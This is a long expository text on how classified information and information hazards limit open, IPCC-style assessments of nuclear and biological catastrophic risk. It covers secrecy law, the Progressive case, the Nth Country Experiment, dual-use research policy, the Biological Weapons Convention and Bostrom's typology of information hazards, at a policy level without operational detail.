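# Classified information and information hazards in open assessments of nuclear and biological risk

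## What an open risk assessment needs and what may be withheld from it

Classified information is information that a state has legally restricted to authorised people for security reasons. An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Both make it harder to produce an open assessment, which is one whose sources, reasoning and expert review outsiders can inspect. The difficulty is greatest for nuclear war, biological attack and, more recently, dangerous AI capabilities, because governments and laboratories withhold much of the evidence.

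Researchers often class such dangers as global catastrophic risks. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster-risk office, uses the term for events that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or change humanity's future course, while leaving recovery possible. The briefing acknowledges that the 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary and, for scale, puts the toll of COVID-19 at around 0.1 per cent. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the treaties and institutions that deal with these risks and finds no central body with the power to foresee them or coordinate responses to them. If governments wanted one, the obvious model would be the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has openly assessed a contested global danger since 1988.

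### How the IPCC works

The IPCC has 195 member countries, and volunteer scientists write its reports. They read what others have published and judge what can be concluded from it, but do no new research for the reports. Their three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and the ways of limiting it.

The IPCC (2013) last amended its current procedures for preparing reports at a session in Batumi, Georgia. A report begins with a scoping meeting to draft an outline. Government representatives then decide whether to commission the report, and with what scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the elected bureau of the working group picks authors from a spread of regions and scientific views where it can. Expert reviewers normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. The experts and governments then have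 at least another eight weeks to comment on a revised draft. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors of that chapter. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment.

During an IPCC review, reviewers must keep the drafts confidential and may not quote them. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC posts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, so anyone can see which objections the authors acted on and which they rejected.

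IPCC authors must also use a fixed vocabulary to state how sure they are, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. They must base their stated confidence on the strength of the evidence and on how far the experts agree. But a 2010 review by the InterAcademy Council, a federation of national science academies, found statements in the IPCC's volume on impacts that expressed high confidence with little evidence. Reviewers can catch such faults only if they can compare the stated confidence with the supporting literature.

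Governments rejoin the process at the end, when they "accept" the long chapters as a whole and "approve" the short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Acceptance means that they regard the text as comprehensive, objective and balanced, without having argued over each sentence. The summary must stay consistent with the chapters, and the organisers consult the chapters' lead authors to ensure this. A delegation can therefore soften a sentence or have it struck out, but it cannot add a finding that the chapters don't support.

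Line-by-line agreement gives the summary unusual authority because every government in the room has endorsed it. It is also slow, and it gives a determined minority a lot of power. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next set of reports should appear. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting lists India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation after a UN review of climate action that ends in 2028, too late to inform it. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that a resumed session on 4 December agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March.

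Some members want to keep approval by consensus. In a submission that the IPCC (2026) circulated in March, India holds that without consensus there can be no approval and no report. The United Kingdom asked for a vote on procedural questions where consensus fails. The dispute would matter even more for a panel on nuclear risk, because the states that hold the relevant secrets would each have something close to a veto over the wording of the summary. A delegation could object to a sentence for reasons it was forbidden to explain.

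### The rule on sources that are not public

The IPCC allows evidence that the public cannot get. In the annex to its procedures that covers literature, it gives priority to peer-reviewed work but accepts that reports from governments, industry and research institutions can hold crucial information. Authors who use such reports are responsible for checking their quality. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results are not acceptable sources, and newspapers and magazines generally are not either.

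For a source that is neither publicly nor commercially available, the annex lays down a chain of custody:

1. The authors send the full reference and a copy to the working group's technical support unit, the small staff that serves the authors.
2. During the review, the working group's co-chairs give the source to any reviewer who asks for it.
3. After publication, the IPCC secretariat in Geneva stores the source, so that it is at hand if someone later alleges an error.

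The source appears in the reference list with all the others. Governments tightened these rules in 2011, after errors in the fourth assessment report led to a review by the InterAcademy Council. The rules still stand, and the IPCC's chronology of rule changes, prepared for its March 2026 session, shows no later amendment to the annex on literature (IPCC, 2026). At that session, governments left any wider review of the procedures to future meetings (IPCC, *Decisions adopted by the Panel*, 2026).

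The annex does not mention classified information, but its rules largely exclude it. A lead author who sent a secret intelligence estimate to the support unit would probably commit a crime. The co-chairs would then have to give the estimate to any reviewer who requested it, from any country, and the secretariat would keep a copy in an ordinary archive. If an official briefed the authors in private instead, the briefing would be much like a personal communication. A government could not use the review to introduce secret evidence either, because the IPCC publishes the comments, and a comment that classified data contradicted a chapter would give its authors nothing to cite.

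The rule requires that critics be able to obtain the source. Material that is merely private, such as a company's unpublished measurements, can therefore be used if its owner lets reviewers see it.

Published material that could help an attacker raises the opposite problem, because it passes the test easily. The annex has no provision for omitting dangerous references, so a panel that followed it exactly would print a full citation even to the paper most useful to an attacker, along with an expert judgement of its quality. That would create an attention hazard, the added risk from pointing out an especially potent possibility, even one already public. Climate scientists have rarely had to worry about this, because findings such as the rate at which an ice sheet is melting don't help anyone cause harm.

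### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

How much an assessment loses to secrecy depends on which part of the risk the missing evidence concerns. Analysts of terrorism commonly split a risk into three factors and multiply them:

R = T × V × C

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Henry Willis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, defines the threat T as the probability that someone attacks a given target in a given way within a given period. The vulnerability V is the probability that an attempted attack does damage, and the consequence C is the expected harm if it does. The same three terms work for nuclear war and biological attack if "threat" also covers a leader who launches weapons because of a false alarm.

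| Factor | Question | Nuclear war | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might act, and how likely is it? | Leaders' intentions, alert levels, false alarms | States or groups that want a weapon |
| Vulnerability | Which routes would work? | Weak points in defences, warning and command systems | Agents and methods that would get past present defences |
| Consequence | How much harm follows? | Blast, fire, fallout, cooling, lost harvests | Spread of disease, deaths, strain on hospitals |

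Disaster specialists break risk down differently, and their use of the word "vulnerability" can mislead. Stauffer and colleagues divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, where vulnerability means the conditions that make people or systems susceptible to harm, such as poverty or bad housing. This scheme suits floods and earthquakes, but it has no separate category for an adversary who chooses when and how to strike.

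The adversary makes the first two factors hard to study in public. Evidence about intentions comes largely from intelligence services, which protect their sources, and evidence about which routes would work is close to a set of instructions. Biology also lacks an international inspectorate to produce a public record. Rhodes and Kemp point out that the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has no verification regime, and that attempts to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s. Its support unit had a staff of three, compared with about 500 at the body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty. Rhodes and Kemp also surveyed asteroid risk, which involves no adversary. Astronomers share their data and analysis freely, and the chance of an impact can be calculated in public.

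Consequences are usually the most open part of an assessment. They depend on physics, epidemiology, population figures and harvests, which scientists in many countries study with data that anyone can obtain. An estimate of how many people would die also gives little help to someone trying to kill them. The US government itself published a standard handbook, Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, whose last edition appeared in 1977. Stauffer and colleagues were able to use an ordinary survey to ask specialists which of 302 listed hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe, and by what mechanism. From the 254 responses, they identified ten hazards, including nuclear winter and deadly pandemics.

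The harm from a nuclear war depends on how many weapons are used and what they hit, so even a purely physical study needs an attack scenario, and the war plans that would provide one are classified. The harm from an engineered pathogen depends on properties that it may be unwise to describe publicly.

Estimating risk requires knowing how likely a successful attack is, as well as how much harm it would do. In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, the chance that it succeeds is 10 per cent, and a successful attack kills a million people. The expected toll is then 1,000 deaths a year. If the panel knows the chance of success and the death count exactly, but can place the yearly chance of an attack only between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the expected toll could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 deaths a year. Refining the death count would not narrow that range.

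Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, objected in 2008 that the formula's factors are not independent, because an intelligent attacker looks for a route that works and a target that matters, which makes threat depend on vulnerability and consequence. His objection is a reason for a panel not to estimate the open factor alone and leave the closed ones to others. Separating the factors is still useful for showing where the evidence lies.

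### Secret, hazardous, both or neither

Classification is a legal status that a government can give or remove. Whether information is hazardous depends on what people could do with it, regardless of its legal status. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, described many types of hazard, most of which have nothing to do with state secrets. Four cases show how classified information and hazardous information differ.

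The engineering drawings of a working nuclear weapon are classified and hazardous. People writing an open assessment have no lawful access to them and should not publish them even if they did.

The US government classified the size of its nuclear stockpile until May 2010, when the Defense Department announced that it had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Until then, anyone estimating the effects of a large nuclear war had to rely on outsiders' guesses. Nobody has shown that the announcement helped an attacker.

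In 2018 a team led from the University of Alberta published an open-access paper describing how it had reconstructed horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. No government had classified the work. Biosecurity specialists objected that it made smallpox itself easier to make. The team replied that the work served vaccine research and that such a synthesis was already known to be possible.

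National harvest statistics are neither secret nor dangerous, though a study of famine after a nuclear war cannot do without them.

Classified information and information hazards also need different remedies. A government can reduce or remove the obstacle of classification by releasing a stockpile figure or clearing a few experts to read it. Clearance does not help with the horsepox paper, which is already public. The panel has to decide how much of it to repeat, because secrecy law does not settle that question.

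A subject can also become closed to outsiders when little of it is secret or hazardous. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how this happens in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with standing, usually a political leader or an official, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valued, such as the state, and asks for measures outside the normal rules of politics. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue has been "securitised". The term describes how people treat a danger, however large or small it is. Buzan and his colleagues mostly regarded securitisation as a failure and preferred to return issues to normal debate. States treat a securitised hazard as a matter of national security and so remove it from ordinary open debate. Officials may decline to discuss even its unclassified side, and research money may come with conditions on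 publication.

The evidence on climate change has mostly been open to outsiders, even when disputes over it were bitter, and the IPCC developed its procedures under those conditions. Important evidence on nuclear war has been secret since 1945. An international panel on global catastrophic risks would have to apply the IPCC's procedures to subjects where some evidence is withheld. It could probably estimate many consequences much as the IPCC does, but the evidence on threats and vulnerabilities would be partly in classified files that its reviewers could not read and partly in papers that it would hesitate to cite. How far can such a panel judge a risk when outsiders can check only some of the evidence, and what, if anything, should it accept in place of the rest?

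## Why states keep nuclear, intelligence and biological data secret

In the United States, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it until an official releases it, whereas biological research is open unless an official acts to restrict it. A government's reason for withholding information determines what a panel can hope to obtain. No government will negotiate over releasing a weapon design, but several have published the size of their nuclear stockpiles and later reversed that decision.

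### How nuclear weapons information becomes secret

The American rule began as wartime practice. As Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*, everything about atomic energy was "born classified" inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they considered releasing some of the information, around the end of the war. Congress made the practice law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of Restricted Data. It rewrote the Act in 1954, partly to let private companies build reactors and allies receive some of the information.

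Restricted Data now means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have released. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. The lawyer James Goodale pointed out in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that on this theory the government need not show that anyone ever classified the information, or that it leaked from a government file. Other information becomes classified only once an official decides that it needs protection.

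The current procedure, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), runs as follows:

1. Someone produces new information that fits the definition. The government presumes it to be classified from that moment.
2. The director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides whether it should stay so. The director weighs seven criteria, among them whether the facts are already widely known, whether they would help a state or a terrorist group to make a weapon, and whether publication would serve public debate. If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify.
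3. The decision goes into a classification guide, which trained staff apply to individual documents.
4. If the information came from private people working without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it. The department must then announce publicly that it has done so, though it need not give details.

Most classified documents come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, but Restricted Data never does. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the Energy Department to review the material continuously and to release what it can "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Facts about the military use of weapons, such as stockpile numbers, can move into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. The Energy and Defense Departments must both agree to release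 this information.

A leak does not declassify Restricted Data. People with access to it may not confirm, correct or expand on anything in the open literature that they suspect is classified, because commenting would reveal which published claims are right. Former weapons designers who joined a panel therefore could not say whether such material was accurate. The US government also could not simply give the panel its files, because the statute forbids sharing Restricted Data with other nations except under specific agreements, and it provides for these only with nations and regional defence organisations.

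The regulations also allow officials to classify two or more unclassified facts, even public ones, if combining them produces a classified statement. Officials can also classify a large compilation of unclassified items if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. A literature review is this kind of compilation. Officials do not mark documents classified on this ground paragraph by paragraph, so even a cleared reader cannot tell which parts would be harmless alone.

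The regulations presume that generic weapons effects, basic science, and information solely about public health or the environment are unclassified. They presume that detailed designs, specific deployments, and the vulnerability of US weapons to sabotage or unauthorised use are Restricted Data. An assessor can therefore use public information to study the consequences of a nuclear explosion, but the evidence on whether someone could set off a weapon without authority is classified.

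France reaches a similar result through different laws. Its criminal law on defence secrets protects only information that the state has classified, so no information is automatically secret from its creation, as some is in the United States. Most French secrets eventually become open to researchers, but a 2008 law permanently closes public archives that would help someone design, make, use or locate nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

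### A magazine article and a laboratory experiment

The US government tested its power over private authors in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, had asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland maintained that the information was in the public domain. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

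In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the government sought to stop a magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Its lawyers argued that the government could restrict even public information once a writer had combined it in a sufficiently dangerous way. Judge Robert Warren found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, and gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of capable scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some unproductive lines of research. He weighed a curtailed right to publish against the possibility of "thermonuclear annihilation" and barred publication. To the court's knowledge, this was the first restraint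 of its kind in US history.

The ban held for about six months. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, explained the main concepts in a letter to a different senator. A Madison newspaper published Hansen's letter in September, and the Justice Department dropped its effort to suppress the information a day later, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

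No appeal court ruled on whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen has worked out, so that question is still unsettled. The case is also weaker evidence than it looks that public sources contained the secret. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected sympathetic laboratory scientists of helping the writers. The lawsuit certainly showed every reader that Morland was broadly right. Five countries had the hydrogen bomb at the time. India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017 claimed to have tested one, and no public evidence ties either claim to the article.

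The Livermore weapons laboratory in California had already run a more careful test, called the Nth Country Experiment after whichever state might get the bomb next. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified literature. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records, the designers avoided classified material and communicated with their supervisors only in writing, to prevent nonverbal hints. They could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified calculations. After about three years, and three person-years of work, they had a design that Livermore's experts judged would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

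So by 1967 secrecy about design could not stop a state that had good physicists and enough time. But James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since the participants ranked in the top quarter of American PhDs in the field. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists had not known. And they did not have to build the bomb or make the explosive material for it. The report estimated that a typical plant for that material would cost $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost about $10 million a year to run. Nobody tested whether the group had the tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing, to turn drawings into a working device. The participants saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions, which fits Warren's view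 that secrecy could still delay a state seeking one.

The designers needed security clearances to take part, because whatever they invented from public sources would be classified as soon as it existed. When the Department of Energy released the report decades later, it removed the bibliography. Every item on it was unclassified when the designers read it, but the full list would show which parts of a very large literature they found useful.

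### The reasons for secrecy, and how well they hold up

Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is the most defensible motive for secrecy, though it is not a reason to hide how many warheads a country owns. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers may not assist, encourage or induce any other state to acquire nuclear weapons, and publishing a working design would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But American secrecy predates the treaty by two decades, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined it, also keep their nuclear secrets. Cases such as that of Abdul Qadeer Khan are evidence that technical information matters. Khan, a metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North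 Korea.

Governments also want to keep their forces safe from attack. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) calls this an enemy hazard, because a potential enemy who obtains the information becomes stronger and so more of a threat. The argument clearly holds for the position of a missile submarine or a flaw in a warning system, but it is weaker for weapon totals. The United States and Russia told each other how many missiles and bombers they had deployed, and at which bases, under New START, the treaty that limited their long-range forces from 2011. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 without publishing them. These governments told their chief rival what they kept from their own citizens, though they may have been worried about a third country. A state with only a few dozen warheads has a better case for secrecy, because an attacker who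 knew how many there were and where they were kept might hope to destroy them all.

A threat can also depend on ambiguity. Bostrom defines a commitment hazard as the risk that information will weaken someone's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold can no longer judge when to swerve, so a sensible opponent gives way. In nuclear strategy, an all-out first strike would be so ruinous for the attacker that a threat to launch one is hard to believe. A threat to do something that only raises the chance of war is easier to believe, but it works only while nobody can predict how leaders would behave in the crisis, so information that made their behaviour predictable would remove the threat.

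Bostrom says only that such thinking may have led the Cold War superpowers to keep their postures vague. Britain is vague as a matter of stated policy, and cited deliberate ambiguity in 2021 when it stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile. It is hard to test whether vagueness about numbers deters anyone, but Britain and France both published figures for years and there is no sign that this made them easier to attack. Vagueness about intentions is a larger obstacle to risk assessment, because a president may never have decided what would justify a launch, in which case there is no document to declassify.

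Intelligence services also withhold evidence because a finding can reveal how they obtained it. In 1927 the British government read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then changed to a cipher that Britain could not break. States keep much of the evidence about who wants a nuclear or biological weapon secret for this reason. Such evidence is also hard to summarise safely, since even a bare statement that a certain general opposed the programme may point to the one person who heard the general say so. American law has a separate category for information on foreign nuclear programmes, so that intelligence agencies can use it without all the restrictions on Restricted Data.

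Officials have also kept secrets to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, and outsiders who cannot see the withheld material cannot tell these motives from legitimate ones. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum directed staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that might adversely affect public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1953, the Air Force refused to show the widows of three civilian engineers its report on the crash that killed them, saying that the flight had carried secret equipment. The report, which became public in the 1990s, described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment, although an appeals court later found that the Air Force had not committed fraud. Current regulations forbid officials to classify nuclear information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to spare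 a person or an agency embarrassment.

### How much is secret without good reason

Over-classification means restricting information that needs no protection, or restricting information more tightly or for longer than necessary. Most estimates of how common it is are insiders' guesses. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of all classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of September 2001, said the same of three-quarters of the secret material he had read for it. Neither estimate was based on a sample or referred to weapon designs.

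Governments have sometimes kept information secret even when it was very old or already public. The CIA kept First World War recipes for invisible ink secret until 2011. In 2006 historians found that reviewers had been blacking out the numbers of American missiles in Cold War documents, although a defense secretary had publicly given Congress the same numbers in 1971. Reviewers have also treated records of the Nth Country Experiment inconsistently. The National Security Archive noticed that one report openly discusses why the designers chose their type of weapon, while a second report on the same project is so heavily redacted that no such discussion survives. The Archive has appealed, though it accepts that design information deserves special protection.

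The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on disclosing the total size of its nuclear stockpile, though the size has stayed much the same. It disclosed the figure in 2010 and continued to release it until 2019, when it refused without giving a reason. In 2021, under another president, it published the figures for the years it had withheld.

Reviewers can also withhold information that could safely be released. Under the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*, the Secretary of Energy must report to Congress every quarter on any Restricted Data inadvertently released in declassified files. Reviewers who know that Congress tracks only these releases have a reason to err toward withholding. An interagency panel hears appeals over ordinary classified information and has often overruled the agency that wanted to withhold it, but it has no authority over Restricted Data,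 on which the Department of Energy makes the final decision.

### What nuclear states disclose in 2026

Governments publish less about their nuclear arsenals than they did a few years ago. New START had been the main source of official information on the two largest, those of the United States and Russia. Each country reported its deployed warheads and launchers twice a year, and the totals became public. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Neither country now releases the treaty totals, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that publishes the standard annual estimates.

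France followed a month later. On 2 March President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the arsenal and announced that "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal" (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the current total at around 290 warheads and describes the decision to stop disclosing it as a break with decades of openness.

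| State | What it tells the public about the size of its arsenal |
|---|---|
| United States | A total of 3,748 warheads for September 2023, released in 2024; no more treaty data |
| Russia | No total; no more treaty data |
| United Kingdom | An upper limit of 260 warheads, set in 2021; no current stockpile |
| France | Nothing further since March 2026 |
| China, India, Pakistan, North Korea | No official total |
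| Israel | Does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons |

Outsiders can still estimate how many warheads states have. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives a world total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 620 in China and perhaps 60 in North Korea. The world total is less exact than it looks because it combines estimates of very uneven quality. Some large installations are also hard to hide. Independent researchers found China's new missile silo fields in commercial satellite pictures in 2021. However, a picture of a silo does not show whether it holds a missile or how many warheads the missile carries.

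Diplomacy is unlikely to fill the gap soon. In 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty encouraged the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on a standard form for reporting. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. SIPRI expects the trend towards secrecy to continue. Open assessments that use the size of the French arsenal will have to give a wider range in 2030 than they could have in 2025.

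### Biology starts from openness

American biologists work under a presumption of openness, which President Ronald Reagan set out in a 1985 directive when officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring Western science. The directive covered all fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) quotes its central rule that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Under the directive, if national security requires control, the government should classify the work and should decide on this before it awards the grant. Germany goes further and protects freedom of research in its constitution.

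Biological knowledge is harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons knowledge. Scientists published the discovery of nuclear fission in open journals in 1939, but governments soon moved the weapons work into their own secret laboratories and could control the rare materials it required. Biological knowledge comes from thousands of hospitals, universities and companies, which need it to treat patients. Lewis and colleagues add that no sharp line separates harmless from dangerous biology. For example, a finding about how a common drug works could help someone make a germ that resists it.

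Biodefence is the part of the subject that governments most often classify. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the White House gave the health and agriculture secretaries the power to classify information, which they had not had before. The Department of Homeland Security has since produced assessments of bioterrorism that rank agents and scenarios. It keeps the details secret because a ranking of the attacks a country is worst defended against would be a clear attention hazard. An international panel would want similar information for its own assessment.

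Export controls also restrict some unclassified work, including listed organisms and equipment. They can cover technical know-how sent abroad, but usually exempt basic research and anything already public. The Dutch government tried to extend them to a scientific manuscript during the dispute over experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Lewis and colleagues report that critics consider both export controls and classification poorly suited to biology.

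The United States has relied instead on rules for dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. These rules apply mainly when a scientist seeks funding, so they withhold dangerous knowledge mainly by preventing the research that would produce it. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces them from 2012. Under the first policy, a project got extra scrutiny if it involved one of 15 dangerous agents or toxins and could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. The funding agency then weighed risks against benefits and could refuse funding. In 2013 the health department added a stricter review for certain flu experiments. One condition was that researchers expected to share their results widely, because otherwise the public would bear the risk of the experiment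 and get little of the benefit.

A May 2024 policy merged the earlier, separate policies, and Epstein finds two weaknesses in it. Like its predecessors, it applies only to research that the government funds. It also drops an earlier condition that scientists create a dangerous virus only if it could plausibly arise in nature. Without that condition, a project could create the threat it was meant to study. On 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and called for a plan to cover privately funded work as well. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

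The health department's committee that reviewed research on enhanced pathogens did not publish its members' names or its reasoning. When news came out in 2019 that it had approved two influenza projects, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby objected that outsiders could not judge whether the benefits justified the risk. An assessor could eventually read the results of such an experiment, but not the government's own estimate of how dangerous it was.

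### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does little to make up for what states withhold. It has no verification system, so no international body routinely visits laboratories or checks declarations. Compliance is also hard to judge from outside because the Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden organisms. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may hold the same bacterium and grow it in the same kind of tank, so the difference lies largely in what the staff intend. Measuring quantities, which helps nuclear inspectors detect missing plutonium, is much less useful for bacteria because a stock can be regrown from a single vial.

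The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries, or official keepers, of the Biological Weapons Convention. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history and hid it behind a civilian front organisation. Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

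Secret defensive work also causes suspicion. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how well such a weapon would spread its contents. American officials considered the project defensive and therefore legal. Other specialists thought it came close to breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and would have immediately said the same of such a project in Iran. Weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

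Members of the Biological Weapons Convention send one another yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and defence programmes. Nobody checks these declarations, only about half of the members submit one in a typical year, and many are not public. Other information comes from governments' accusations. The US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but the public versions give little of the evidence. Russia denies having one, and in 2022 it accused the United States of running military biological projects in Ukraine and asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate the alleged use of a biological weapon, but has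 no comparable power to investigate a programme when no use is alleged.

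## How a published risk pathway can help an attacker

A panel could write a dangerous report using only unclassified papers. It would have to describe risk pathways, the sequences of steps by which a hazard leads to harm, and judge which matter most. An attacker choosing a method has to do much the same work. Whether the panel should publish its findings depends on how much they would help attackers compared with defenders.

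### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards partly by how the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough guidance for a well-prepared developer. Just showing that something is possible can prompt others to work on it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to particular data or ideas, even if they are already published.

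Drawing attention to a risk pathway can help an attacker because, in Bostrom's words, "an adversary faces a vast search task". There are more ways to do harm than an attacker can try, so anyone who shortens the list does part of the attacker's work. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at finding their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their findings are to an enemy.

A published risk assessment saves an attacker time even if, unlike most laboratory experiments, it adds no new facts to the literature. The experts who write it search hundreds of papers, discard the routes that would fail, combine findings from separate fields and rank what is left. The attacker also has reason to trust the ranking, because these experts tried hard to get it right.

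The usual safeguards in biology would probably miss a ranked list of known routes to an attack. In 2003 a committee of the US National Academies proposed a security review for seven kinds of experiment, which Rappert (2014) lists in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. All seven concern what a scientist does to a pathogen, a toxin or a defence against them. Reviewers seldom object even to experiments. Rappert reports that the Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 and rejected none on security grounds.

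Officials also worry about combinations of public facts on subjects other than nuclear weapons. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, describes how Sean Gorman, a doctoral student, used public sources to map the fibre-optic network connecting American industry. One official called the result a "cookbook", and the university, at the government's urging, allowed only general summaries to be published. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, cite the same map as an argument for openness, because it also revealed cheap ways to make the network sturdier.

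The style of a description can also create risk. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description will trigger states of mind that dry prose would not. Boyd recounts that after September 2001 analysts published many fictional attack plots, with details such as moonless nights and convoys of vans. A panel can say that a class of attack is feasible without narrating one. The panel may also suffer from what Bostrom calls a signalling hazard, in which able researchers avoid subjects that attract cranks because they fear being taken for cranks themselves.

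### Missing pieces and the attacker's skill

Most serious attacks require several pieces of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing one piece does less harm the more of the others remain unknown, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous to reveal. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a group's chances of completing them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.009. Publishing a complete solution to the easiest step would raise that to 0.01, while publishing one to the hardest step would raise it to 0.45. The hardest step might not require an experimental result. Lewis and colleagues point out that it could be a broadly useful technique or a practical skill.

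The harm also depends on who reads the pathway. Even with perfect knowledge, only a large organisation such as a state can build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in banking software. Lewis and colleagues note that the same biological finding may be dangerous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a would-be bioterrorist does. Sharing an easily discovered fact does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but it may do more if they are many and unskilled, because most of them might never have discovered it alone.

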